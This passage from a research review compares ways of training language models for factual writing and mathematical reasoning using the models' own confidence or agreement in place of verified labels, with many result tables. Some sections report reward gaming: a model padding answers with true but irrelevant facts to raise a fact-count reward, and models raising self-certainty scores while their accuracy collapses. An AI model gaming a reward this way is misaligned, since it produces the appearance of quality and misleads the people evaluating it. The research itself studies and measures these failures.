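| Biographies | Before preference training | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70.1% |
| Biographies | Confidence labels | 11.31 | 2.06 | 84.6% |
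| Biographies | Wikipedia labels | 17.06 | 2.00 | 89.5% |
| Biographies | Chat model | 19.03 | 6.41 | 74.8% |
| Medical | Before preference training | 11.75 | 6.75 | 63.5% |
| Medical | Confidence labels | 11.41 | 4.80 | 70.4% |
| Medical | Wikipedia labels | 12.53 | 3.47 | 78.3% |
| Medical | Chat model | 9.63 | 5.50 | 63.6% |

On biographies, models trained with confidence labels and with Wikipedia labels made almost the same number of errors. Nearly all of the gap between 84.6% and 89.5% comes from the number of correct facts, which fell slightly with confidence labels and rose by 40% with Wikipedia labels. This may be because an obscure but true detail that the model recalls only some of the time raises a text's Wikipedia score but lowers its confidence score, so Wikipedia labels would encourage such details and confidence labels would discourage them.

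Llama-1 showed the same pattern. Confidence labels raised its accuracy on biographies from 56.8% to 78.3%, close to the 81.2% from Wikipedia labels, but the number of correct facts fell from 13.78 to 10.59.

Training on confidence labels doesn't always reduce the number of correct facts. When Tian and colleagues used these labels to train the chat model further, the average number of correct facts in its biographies rose from 19.03 to 20.91, and the average number of errors fell from 6.41 to 4.84. Accuracy rose to 81.2%, compared with 83.1% with Wikipedia labels.

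Training on confidence labels helped less with medical questions than with biographies. On biographies, confidence labels achieved 75% of the improvement that Wikipedia labels gave Llama-2 and 88% for Llama-1. On medical questions, the figures were 47% and 16%. Llama-1's medical answers went only from 63.0% to 64.2% correct, and they contained slightly more errors than before. Many medical questions, such as those about the symptoms of a stroke, have several right answers, which lowers agreement scores. This may explain part of the difference, but the study did not test it.

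FActScore both made the Wikipedia labels and graded the results, which could favor the model trained on those labels. Tian and colleagues therefore paid people to check texts from Llama-1 before and after training on Wikipedia labels. In these human checks, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 84.6% on biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% on medical questions, so the improvement was real. Texts from the model trained on confidence labels were not checked this way, so the size of the gap between the two methods is less certain. The test sets were also small, with 59 biography subjects and 50 medical conditions.

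Both kinds of training made sentences simpler and more direct, and some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order. GPT-4 judged the texts from the Wikipedia-trained model less conversational in 77.5% of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 65.6% of 32 for Llama-2.

### What fact-checking costs

The fact-checkers whom Tian and colleagues cite charged about $4 and took about nine minutes per biography. At those rates, checking the 2,960 training biographies would have cost about $11,700 and taken 444 hours. Newer projects need more checking. For *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of about 4,000 prompts to make preference pairs. Checking those answers by hand would have cost about $160,000 at the same rate. They used automatic checking throughout and, because of the expense, did not pay people to confirm their results.

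Chen, Kulikov and colleagues check answers with VeriScore, which extracts claims and searches Google for evidence. The original program took about two minutes per answer. They cut this to less than five seconds by running the steps in parallel, using eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 high-end processors.

Confidence labels for long writing also require many model calls. Llama-1's biographies contained about 26 claims each before preference training, so labelling ten biographies of one person takes more than 5,000 sampled answers, and GPT-3.5 must also process about 260 claims. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues estimated that factuality tuning would need two million GPT-3.5 calls on their training set of 2,097 prompts, and left it out of their comparison partly for that reason.

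### Asking whether each claim is true

P(True) avoids the problem of the largest group because the model judges each claim directly. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used it in place of repeated answers. GPT-3.5 still extracts the claims and writes the questions, and each text's rank depends on the average P(True) of its claims. The highest-ranked share of texts become preferred answers, each paired with the remaining texts, and DPO trains the model on these pairs.

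The models were overconfident when they judged their own claims this way. Uniform overconfidence would not have changed the ranking, but Zhang and colleagues wanted to improve the judgments themselves, and developed Self-Knowledge Tuning to do so. The model answers a question several times, and a separate language model compares each answer with a known correct one. If the two mean the same thing, the right verdict on that answer is "True", and otherwise it is "False". Training then minimizes this loss:

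$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\log \pi(r_+ \mid q, a) - \log \pi(r_- \mid q, a)\big)$$

Here *q* is the question, *a* is the model's answer, *r*₊ is the right verdict and *r*₋ the wrong one. The expression inside the outer logarithm equals π(*r*₊)/(π(*r*₊) + π(*r*₋)), the right verdict's share of the two verdicts' combined probability. Repeated answers stay in the data, so the answers the model gives most often get the most weight.

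Self-Knowledge Tuning improved how well the scores ranked answers, as well as their calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC of Llama-2-7B's P(True) scores rose from 0.595 to 0.671 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 0.513 to 0.590 on TruthfulQA. On a test of common sense, where P(True) already worked well, it rose from 0.798 to 0.847.

The next table shows what happened when Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to write biographies using each kind of score.

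| Training | Correct facts | Errors | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.84 | 12.65 | 40.5% |
| Agreement among resampled answers | 12.64 | 16.16 | 42.7% |
| P(True) | 8.46 | 11.17 | 42.7% |
| P(True) after Self-Knowledge Tuning | 12.12 | 14.44 | 46.5% |

Plain P(True) and resampling gave the same accuracy, but the model trained on P(True) wrote slightly fewer facts, while the one trained on resampled answers wrote many more, both right and wrong. Self-Knowledge Tuning gave the highest accuracy. Its biographies had more errors than before preference training, but correct facts increased by a larger proportion. The result was better for Llama-1, where errors fell from 16.92 to 13.49 and accuracy rose from 30.7% to 38.3%.

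Resampling raised Llama-2's accuracy by only 2.2 points here, compared with 14.5 in the original study. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be because they used far fewer training prompts. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how well resampling can work, although every method in the table had the same limitation.

Self-Knowledge Tuning also had a clear advantage on short answers. On TruthfulQA, the share of Llama-2's answers that were both true and informative rose from 39.0% to 41.1% with plain P(True), to 42.3% when the preferred answers came from the largest group with the same meaning, and to 53.4% with Self-Knowledge Tuning.

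These gains depended on verified labels as well as the model's own confidence. Self-Knowledge Tuning taught the model to judge claims using about 82,000 prompts from Wikipedia and a collection of multiple-choice tests, with the model's answers marked against correct ones. The model's judgments were then used to label the biographies. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as relying solely on internal knowledge, although only the task itself needs no labels.

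### Counting agreement between sentences

Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues scored the text itself, without the stronger model. Their method, ACPO, samples 30 answers to a prompt and treats every sentence as one claim. A small embedding model turns the sentences into vectors, and a clustering program groups those with similar meanings. A sentence adds one point to its answer's score if its group has at least two members and subtracts one if it stands alone. The answers with the highest and lowest scores become the preference pair.

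For example, an answer with six shared sentences and four unique ones scores 6 − 4 = 2. A false sentence now lowers the score if nothing else in the batch resembles it. But a sentence adds a point if there is even one similar sentence among the 30 answers, so a mistake the model makes repeatedly still raises an answer's score.

The researchers compared ACPO with FactAlign, an earlier method that trains on claims checked against Wikipedia. Each cell gives the accuracy and the average number of claims per answer. LongFact is a set of prompts that ask for detailed answers on many subjects.

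| Model and test | Before | Wikipedia labels | Agreement labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LongFact | 79.8% of 121 | 83.3% of 120 | 82.1% of 144 |
| Llama-3-8B, biographies | 55.9% of 61 | 57.1% of 57 | 58.0% of 68 |
| Phi-3 Mini, LongFact | 78.0% of 90 | 81.2% of 114 | 84.6% of 71 |
| Phi-3 Mini, biographies | 41.7% of 88 | 47.1% of 101 | 51.8% of 67 |

Agreement labels gave higher accuracy in three of the four rows and averaged 1.95 points higher across all four. For Llama-3, they also produced more correct claims, about 118 per LongFact answer, compared with 100 for Wikipedia labels. Phi-3 became more accurate by writing less. Its biographies had about 35 correct claims with agreement labels, 48 with Wikipedia labels and 37 before training.

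The difference between the models probably comes from adding up the points instead of averaging them. Phi-3's samples contained three isolated groups of sentences for every shared one, compared with 1.8 for Llama-3, so a long answer from Phi-3 was more likely to lose points. Phi-3's preferred answers were about 6% shorter than the rejected ones, while Llama-3's were about 5% longer. But length alone does not explain the improvement, because training Phi-3 to prefer the shortest answer gave only 42.8% accuracy on biographies, and training it to prefer the longest gave 41.3%.

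This is the best evidence that confidence labels can match checked ones, but the methods compared also differ in other ways. ACPO trains with DPO, while FactAlign trains with KTO and uses labels for individual claims. Either difference could account for a two-point gap.

After a second round of sampling, labelling and training, Phi-3's answers agreed with one another more than after the first, but accuracy on biographies fell from 51.8% to 48.2%. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the training prompts.

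ACPO is much cheaper than checking. Scoring the samples for one prompt took 3.3 seconds, compared with 922 seconds when GPT-4 verified every sentence.

### Has the gap to checked labels closed?

The gap has closed for accuracy in some tests but usually not for detail. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-14B in several ways and measured both accuracy and detail. In the next table, precision is the share of claims that outside sources support. Recall measures the number of supported claims against a fixed target, which is 32 for LongWiki (questions based on Wikipedia articles) and 64 for LongFact.

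| Training | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact precision | LongFact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.435 | 0.661 | 0.685 | 0.614 |
| P(True) | 0.567 | 0.498 | 0.718 | 0.232 |
| FActScore as reward | 0.473 | 0.532 | 0.690 | 0.634 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 0.552 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.776 |

P(True) without Self-Knowledge Tuning gave the highest precision on both tests and the lowest recall. On LongFact, its recall fell by more than 60%, and its answers were better than the original model's in only 8.6% of comparisons, compared with 54.7% for the FActScore reward. The FActScore reward was used with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples new answers during training and reinforces those that score above their group's average. Zhang and colleagues designed the P(True) method for DPO, so the training procedure may also have contributed to the difference.

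Li and colleagues' own method, like confidence labelling, assumes that a model often knows more than it reliably writes. Before training, they sampled eight answers to each prompt, extracted the claims and checked them against Wikipedia. They used the supported claims as a checklist for the prompt, and trained a small model on both the supported and refuted claims to predict whether a claim is true. They then rewarded the main model's answers for covering the checklist and for making claims that the small model rated as true. This taught the main model to state facts that it could already produce and that Wikipedia supported.

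Checked labels can also make writing less detailed if they reward only the average truth of the claims. When Li and colleagues dropped the checklist and kept only the predictions of truth, LongWiki precision rose to 0.724 and recall fell to 0.369. Averaging over claims therefore explains part of the loss of detail with confidence labels, because a model can raise any average by leaving out doubtful claims.

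Rewarding the number of correct facts is only a partial remedy. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward for both accuracy and the number of supported facts. On average across six tests, accuracy rose from 45.0% to 74.5% and supported facts rose from 23.5 to 38.3 per answer, but a judge model preferred the new answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time. The model had learned to pad its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said that he practised immigration law, then wrote at length about immigration law in general. Confidence labels would not prevent this, since a model may have high confidence in such general facts.

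DPO on VeriScore labels had a similar weakness, with 67.8% accuracy but a win rate of 37.8%. The researchers got a better balance with GRPO by rewarding both accuracy and improvement over the original model's answer. Accuracy reached 68.1%, supported facts rose by 23%, and the new answers won 54.4% of comparisons.

Some 2026 methods use confidence and checked labels for different purposes. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) first trains a model to attach calibrated confidence to each claim, then rewards it for correct claims. The second stage leaves the confidence figures out of the update so that this reward does not distort them.

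Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained probes on the internal activations of Gemma 3 12B to predict which of its claims were false and whether its corrections fixed them. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search provided the labels. The probes then supplied the reward at about a ninetieth of the cost of using Gemini. When the probes also monitored the model's writing and chose the best of 32 possible corrections, the model made 58% fewer false claims. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from placing corrections in the text as the model wrote, which improved what followed, and 13 came from the errors that the corrections fixed.

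## What does training on confidence rankings do to reasoning?

Training on confidence rankings makes models more accurate on mathematics and science questions, in some tests nearly as much as training on known answers does. The advantage of training on known answers is larger when the model answers by majority vote than when it answers each question once. Rankings based only on the final answer also reward solutions that reach it through faulty reasoning.

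Unlike a biography, a mathematics problem usually ends in a single answer, so a simple program can count how many solutions agree.

### Self-Consistency Preference Optimization

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, turned these counts into preference pairs. Their method, SCPO, works in rounds:

1. The model samples eight solutions to each problem, and a program counts the votes for each final answer.
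2. A solution with the most common answer becomes the preferred one, and a solution with the least common answer becomes the rejected one.
3. The pair stays in the data only if the most common answer has at least half the votes.
4. Training gives more weight to pairs with a larger gap in votes.
5. The trained model samples new solutions, and the steps repeat with a stricter threshold.

The model also writes new problems that resemble the originals. These need no answer key, and the vote threshold removes many that are badly posed. If the first eight solutions include none to reject, the model samples eight more at a higher temperature, which produces more varied answers.

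The weight of a pair and its loss are:

$$w = \frac{V(y_w) - V(y_l)}{k}, \qquad \ell = w\left[-\log\sigma\big(\beta h(y_w) - \beta h(y_l)\big) - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

*V*(*y*) is the number of votes for the final answer of solution *y*, and *k* is the number of samples. The first term in the brackets is the DPO loss. The second term directly raises the probability of the preferred solution. It is divided by that solution's length |*y*_w| in tokens, and α sets its strength. If five of eight solutions end in 42, two in 40 and one in 36, the preferred solution in the pair ends in 42, the rejected one ends in 36, and the pair's weight is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5.

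In Prasad and colleagues' comparison, weighting by votes raised single-answer accuracy by 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points over giving every pair the same weight.

### How close does it come to known answers?

For comparison, Prasad and colleagues trained the same models on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, using the answer key. They also combined the two methods, using verified labels for the original problems and agreement labels for the generated ones. The table shows accuracy in percent after two rounds. All the models have 8 billion parameters.

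| Model and test | Answering method | Before | Agreement | Verified | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, GSM8K | One answer | 41.2 | 63.9 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| Llama-3, GSM8K | Vote of eight | 51.8 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3, MATH | One answer | 14.5 | 19.7 | 20.3 | 20.5 |
| Llama-3, MATH | Vote of eight | 18.2 | 24.6 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| Llama-3.1, GSM8K | One answer | 43.1 | 64.2 | 65.5 | 68.5 |
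| Llama-3.1, GSM8K | Vote of eight | 59.6 | 75.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.1, MATH | One answer | 15.7 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1, MATH | Vote of eight | 24.6 | 30.1 | 32.3 | 32.6 |

With one answer per problem, models trained on agreement labels scored an average of 0.5 points lower than models trained on verified labels, though they scored slightly higher in one case. With a majority vote over eight answers, the average gap was 2.6 points. This suggests that agreement training mainly teaches a model to give its majority answer on the first try, while verified labels do more to change the majority answer.

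The two methods trained on different sets of problems. On MATH, only about 600 of the 6,700 original problems passed Llama-3's vote threshold in the first round, and problems the model wrote itself supplied 1,200 more pairs. The verified version had 2,700 pairs, all from original problems. The comparison therefore shows what each method can achieve with the data available to it, but not how much one label raises or lowers accuracy.

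SCPO also used verified labels indirectly. Prasad and colleagues set aside about 800 problems with known answers from each test and used them to choose the training settings and the best checkpoint. None of these answers went into the preference pairs, but a developer without an answer key could not have chosen the settings and checkpoint this way.

The large gains on GSM8K are probably due in large part to the starting models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. When another group applied SCPO to two instruction-tuned models, accuracy rose by only 1.0 to 4.2 points across four tests. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 90.0% to 91.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

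The method also raised an instruction-tuned Llama-3 model's accuracy on ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, from 11.6% to 18.1%, slightly above the 70-billion-parameter version's 17.2%. The model trained with this method had seen the test puzzles themselves, without their solutions, and variations of them. Nearly all the improvement came from easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%. Accuracy on hard puzzles reached only 2.5%. The experiment didn't include a version trained on known solutions for comparison.

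### The rejected answer matters

A simpler use of the same votes is to fine-tune the model only on solutions that reach the majority answer. This gave Llama-3 a single-answer accuracy of 56.7% on GSM8K after two rounds, compared with 63.9% for SCPO. On MATH, the figures were 17.0% and 19.7%.

*Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (Kulkarni, 2025) reports an even larger difference in online shopping. A 3-billion-parameter model used product photographs to choose attributes, such as a suitcase's lock type, from a list. DPO on agreement labels raised its accuracy from 75.1% to 85.7%, while fine-tuning on the majority answers alone lowered it to 66.5%. With more unlabeled products, accuracy kept rising with DPO and fell with fine-tuning.

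Kulkarni suggests that a small model's samples are so similar that fine-tuning on them concentrates probability on the same few tokens and reinforces early mistakes. Preference pairs also give the model an answer to move away from, which may limit this effect. But fine-tuning on majority answers can still help. *Better, Faster* (2026) used majority answers in a different self-training method for several Qwen2.5 models and reported an average gain of 6.14%, slightly less than the gain with known answers.

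### Why wrong majorities do limited damage

An agreement label can't correct a wrong majority on its own question, but training on other questions may, because all the updates change the same parameters. Agreement training can therefore do more than raise a model's confidence in the answers it already gives most often.

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) studied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They used the same sampled solutions to compare the update from rewarding majority answers with the update from rewarding correct ones. In five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the two updates pointed in the same direction once they corrected for the noise of sampling a limited number of problems.

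In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The majority answer was wrong on 76 problems in Qwen3-4B's first training batch. According to a first-order estimate, the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the labels on the other problems outweighed each problem's own wrong label.

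Training on confidence rankings works only if the ranking errors do not all shift the model in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the correct labels at random, and the direction of the update did not change. When they instead reversed the same share by a rule, targeting the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones, the update lost that direction. A confidence score that favors a certain length or format on every problem could do similar harm, even if it reverses only a modest share of the labels.

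Agreement training can therefore turn some wrong majorities into right ones. In Wilson and colleagues' training runs, this happened on new problems about three times as often as resampling alone would explain. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) tested another label-free method, and on every test more majorities went from wrong to right than from right to wrong, although the counts were small.

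In Wilson and colleagues' runs, training on correct answers still led to higher final accuracy for the majority answer. SCPO shows the same pattern, although it uses preference pairs. The argument should carry over to DPO at the start of training, when each pair contributes a similar update and reversing a label reverses that update. It is less certain later in training. SCPO goes through its pairs for up to ten epochs in each round, and Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when training returns to the same problems. Sharing parameters probably also helps less with isolated facts, since learning one cellist's birthplace gives little information about another's.

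### How many votes should a pair need?

A higher vote threshold gives cleaner but fewer pairs. Prasad and colleagues measured this trade-off on MATH with one round of training. They checked the solutions against the answer key, and the third column shows the accuracy of the preferred solutions minus that of the rejected ones.

| Minimum share of votes | Pairs | Accuracy gap in pairs | Accuracy after training |
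|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.4% |
| 0.3 | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.3% |
| 0.5 | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.4% |
| 0.7 | 700 | 68 points | 14.8% |

The accuracy gap equals the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of reversed ones, because pairs with two right or two wrong solutions don't affect the gap. At most about 22% of all pairs can be reversed when the gap is 57 points, and up to 41% when it is 18 points. Cleaner labels improved the model until the threshold reached 0.5. At 0.7, the labels were cleaner still, but the model's final accuracy was barely above its initial 14.5%.

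Kulkarni also got the best result with a threshold of 0.5. The model wrote seven chains of reasoning for each product attribute, and each chain with a minority answer became the rejected half of a pair. Accuracy was 83.0% with a threshold of 0.3 (at least three matching answers out of seven), 85.7% with 0.5 (at least four), 83.1% with 0.7 (at least five) and 82.5% with 0.8 (at least six). If all seven answers match, there is none to reject, so a very strict threshold leaves only cases where a single answer differs.

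Choosing the wrong threshold did little harm in this study, since even the worst one raised accuracy from 75.1% by more than seven points. On MATH, however, a threshold of 0.7 lost almost the whole gain, probably because so few pairs remained. The best threshold likely depends on how many unlabeled questions the developer has. With many more, a stricter threshold could still leave enough pairs to train on.

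Both sweeps used answer keys to find the best threshold, and Kulkarni compared the settings on the same human-checked test set used for the final results. The model had also learned from 627 attributes labeled by GPT-4o-mini before it saw any unlabeled products. Without that step, DPO on agreement labels raised accuracy from 71.7% to 82.6%. Kulkarni did not train a model on verified labels for the 5,000 unlabeled products, so the study can't show how far agreement labels fall short of verified ones.

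### What happens after more rounds?

A second round of SCPO raised single-answer accuracy by 2.4 to 3.8 points in all four combinations of model and test. But Llama-3's majority-vote accuracy fell from 71.5% to 71.1% on GSM8K and from 25.7% to 24.6% on MATH, while Llama-3.1's still improved. A third round raised Llama-3's single-answer accuracy by less than half a point on either test.

The majority answer's share of the vote grew with each round. Some of this growth reflects better accuracy, but Prasad and colleagues also note that preference training reduces variety. As the samples become more alike, voting helps less, and the model produces fewer differing answers to use as rejected examples. Reasoning modes may reduce variety further. Althoubi found that, on questions without a fixed list of options, turning on a reasoning mode cut the number of distinct answers to between 43% and 65%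 of the previous count.

### Right answers with bad reasoning

Every solution with the majority answer gets the same number of votes, even if it contains two errors that cancel out or eliminates the wrong options for false reasons. SCPO picks the preferred solution at random from these solutions, so its reasoning may be flawed.

Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, give an example in which a model correctly chose 0°C as the freezing point of water, but ruled out another option by claiming that 32 was the boiling point in Fahrenheit. A correct answer with faulty reasoning is especially likely on multiple-choice questions, because a model can choose the right option by luck or elimination.

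Their method, CORE-PO, uses P(True) to judge the reasoning as well as the answer. The model first judges whether the reasoning *r* is correct, then whether the answer *a* is correct given that reasoning. The score is the product of the two probabilities:

$$s(r,a) = P(\text{True} \mid x, r)\cdot P(\text{True} \mid x, r, a)$$

If the reasoning gets 0.6 and the answer gets 0.95, the solution scores 0.57, even if every other sample gives the same answer. The model sees four other attempts at the problem while judging the reasoning. In a second version, the model judges each step separately and the scores are averaged.

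CORE-PO samples five solutions per question and trains with online DPO, which keeps making new pairs from the current model instead of using a fixed set. The next table compares it with Jang and colleagues' implementation of SCPO, using one answer per question. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, GPQA contains graduate-level ones, and the MATH results cover only its hardest level.

| Model and test | Multiple choice? | Before | SCPO | CORE-PO |
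|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | No | 84.2 | 85.7 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | No | 22.6 | 25.1 | 24.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | Yes | 84.5 | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | Yes | 32.4 | 33.7 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | No | 90.0 | 91.0 | 91.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | No | 45.4 | 49.6 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | Yes | 89.1 | 91.0 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | Yes | 30.6 | 34.3 | 37.5 |

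CORE-PO beat SCPO by an average of 1.9 points on the multiple-choice tests and 0.2 on the others. This fits the idea that judging the reasoning helps most where the right answer is easy to guess. But SCPO used fixed pairs in two rounds while CORE-PO made new pairs throughout training, which could also explain a lead of this size. Each result comes from a single training run, and the GPQA test has only 509 questions. Most of those questions were also in the training set, without their answers, because training used GPQA's main set, which is part of the extended set used for testing.

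The gap was wider on a task that neither method used for training. In the Game of 24, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24, Llama's accuracy rose from 7.2% to 8.3% with SCPO and to 18.8% with CORE-PO.

Jang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o4-mini check the reasoning. On ARC-Challenge, CORE-PO raised the share of Llama's solutions with correct reasoning from 79.2% to 81.5%. Answer accuracy rose slightly more, so the gap between the two did not shrink. The model's average confidence in its solutions rose much more, from 0.84 to 0.95. Training that rewards high P(True) can raise a model's confidence more than it improves its reasoning.

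No known answers went into CORE-PO's pairs, but the researchers used about 300 labeled ARC-Challenge questions to choose the best checkpoint. They also trained Llama with verified labels on ARC-Challenge, both with and without the reasoning score:

| Training signal | Correct answers | Correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 79.2% |
| Confidence in reasoning and answer | 87.5% | 81.5% |
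| Verified answer | 87.4% | 73.6% |
| Verified answer and confidence in reasoning | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Training on confidence alone matched training on verified answers in accuracy and produced much better reasoning, though the comparison isn't exact because the confidence training set also included questions from the other three tests. Training on verified answers alone made the reasoning worse than before, because the model began to discuss every option at length and made mistakes about the ones it rejected. A verified label on the final answer, like a majority vote, can therefore miss errors in the reasoning. Combining verified labels with confidence gave the best results for both accuracy and reasoning.

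### Confidence in the final answer's tokens

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence as a Reward*, score a solution by how much probability the model gives to the tokens of its final answer:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *A* is the set of token positions in the final answer. The reasoning affects the score because the answer tokens' probabilities are conditioned on it, but the reasoning tokens' own probabilities are not included. This avoids some of the length and style biases that come from averaging over a whole solution.

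Du and colleagues tested how well the score identifies correct solutions on RewardMATH, where each problem comes with one correct solution and nine incorrect ones from various other models. The table shows how often each score from Qwen2.5-7B ranked the correct solution first.

| Score | Correct solution ranked first |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 10.0% |
| Probability of the whole solution | 2.1% |
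| Written rating out of five | 13.3% |
| Yes-or-no verdict on correctness | 16.6% |
| Probability of the final answer | 27.1% |

If the scores of right and wrong solutions followed bell curves of equal width, picking the one right solution out of ten 27% of the time would mean that it beat any one wrong solution about 71% of the time. Larger Qwen models did better, and the one with 32 billion parameters reached 40.2%, compared with 37.3% for the best conventional reward model in the study. The very low result for scoring whole solutions is surprising, because irrelevant tokens would only add noise and bring the result closer to the 10% expected by chance. That score must have favored something about the wrong solutions, such as their style.

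CRew-DPO, the training method based on this score, needs a verified answer for every problem it trains on, although Du and colleagues describe it as self-training without large amounts of labeled data. It samples 30 solutions per problem, uses the answer key to sort them into correct and incorrect, and always prefers a correct solution to an incorrect one. Confidence only decides which of these pairs to use. For each MATH problem, the method keeps the ten pairs with the largest difference in confidence.

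One round of training on MATH problems raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a 500-problem test from 71.2% to 75.0%. Choosing correct–incorrect pairs at random gave 73.0%, so selection by confidence added two points, or ten problems. After a second round, accuracy fell back to 71.4%. The model's ability to judge solutions, measured on RewardMATH, improved in both rounds, from 27.1% to 36.0% and then 38.7%.

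Du and colleagues did not train a version using confidence alone, so we don't know how far it would fall short. In the closest comparison, the model graded its own solutions in writing and trained on the resulting pairs, which were made without the answer key. It reached 74.0% after one round, but its score differed from CRew-DPO's by only five problems, too few to show which method is better.

When both solutions are correct, the one with higher confidence may not be the better one to train on. In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-3 model on correct solutions only, and it learned more from those with the lowest confidence than from those with the highest. They suggest that the low-confidence solutions were more varied. Ranking by confidence would reject these solutions in favor of more predictable ones.

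A developer also needs to recheck the score before using it with a reasoning model. Althoubi found a case where a higher log-probability meant an answer was more likely to be correct with reasoning mode off, but more likely to be wrong with it on, even though the model's weights were the same. Preference pairs built from that score with reasoning on would tend to favor wrong answers.

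## What happens when confidence itself becomes the reward?

When confidence is the reward, a model usually becomes more accurate for the first few dozen training steps and then gets worse, even as its confidence keeps rising. In several experiments, accuracy fell to zero. Newer methods delay or slow the decline by adding a second signal or skipping unclear comparisons.

In DPO, the preference labels stay fixed for a whole round of training. Reinforcement learning samples new answers at every step and scores them with the current model. The average score can then rise because the answers improve or because the model becomes surer of whatever it writes, and the score alone does not distinguish the two.

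### What self-certainty rewards

The most studied reward of this kind is self-certainty, the measure that Kang and colleagues used to choose among 64 answers. Its formula does not include the correct answer, and it has no upper limit. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a position where one token has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each scores about 2.1. If those probabilities change to 0.9997 and 0.0001, the score rises to about 5.5.

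Let *u*_θ(*y*) be the self-certainty of answer *y*, where θ stands for the model's current parameters, which every training step changes. Because the score depends on θ, the slope of the average reward has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[u_\theta(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[u_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,u_\theta(y)\big]$$

The term with log π makes high-scoring answers more likely. The other term raises the score of any answer the model writes, good or bad. In *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried training on the score directly, which follows that other term. Accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed. Their main method, Intuitor, uses only the term with log π. This makes it harder for the model to raise its score without improving its answers, but still possible, because making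 confident answers more likely also tends to make the model's later distributions more concentrated.

### How Intuitor works

Intuitor takes GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt, and replaces the check against a known answer with self-certainty:

1. The model samples seven solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems.
2. The current model's token probabilities give each solution a self-certainty score *u*_i.
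3. The program converts the scores for each problem into advantages, *A*_i = (*u*_i − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Training makes solutions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. It limits the size of each update and penalizes drift from the original model.
5. The updated model writes and scores the next batch.

If four solutions have confidence scores of 20, 21, 22 and 25, their advantages are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The last one gets the strongest push even if all four are wrong. If the reward were instead 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, four wrong solutions would tie and have no effect. Confidence scores of 22.00, 22.01, 22.02 and 22.05 would produce the same advantages, so tiny differences in confidence can count as much as large ones.

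Zhao and colleagues trained several models on 7,500 problems from MATH, once with self-certainty as the reward and once with checked answers. The table shows accuracy in percent on 500 other MATH problems and on CRUXEval, where the model predicts a program's output.

| Model | MATH: before | MATH: checked answers | MATH: self-certainty | CRUXEval: before | CRUXEval: checked answers | CRUXEval: self-certainty |
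|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 0.0 | 32.8 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 | 63.6 | 61.2 | 23.6 | 34.1 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 17.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 49.1 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 | 49.4 | 47.6 | 26.5 | 26.6 | 29.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 23.8 | 21.8 | 21.5 |

On MATH, every model trained with self-certainty as the reward scored within three points of the same model trained with checked answers. On CRUXEval, which neither version trained on, the self-certainty version did better for four of the six models. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the longer explanations that their models learned to write before answering.

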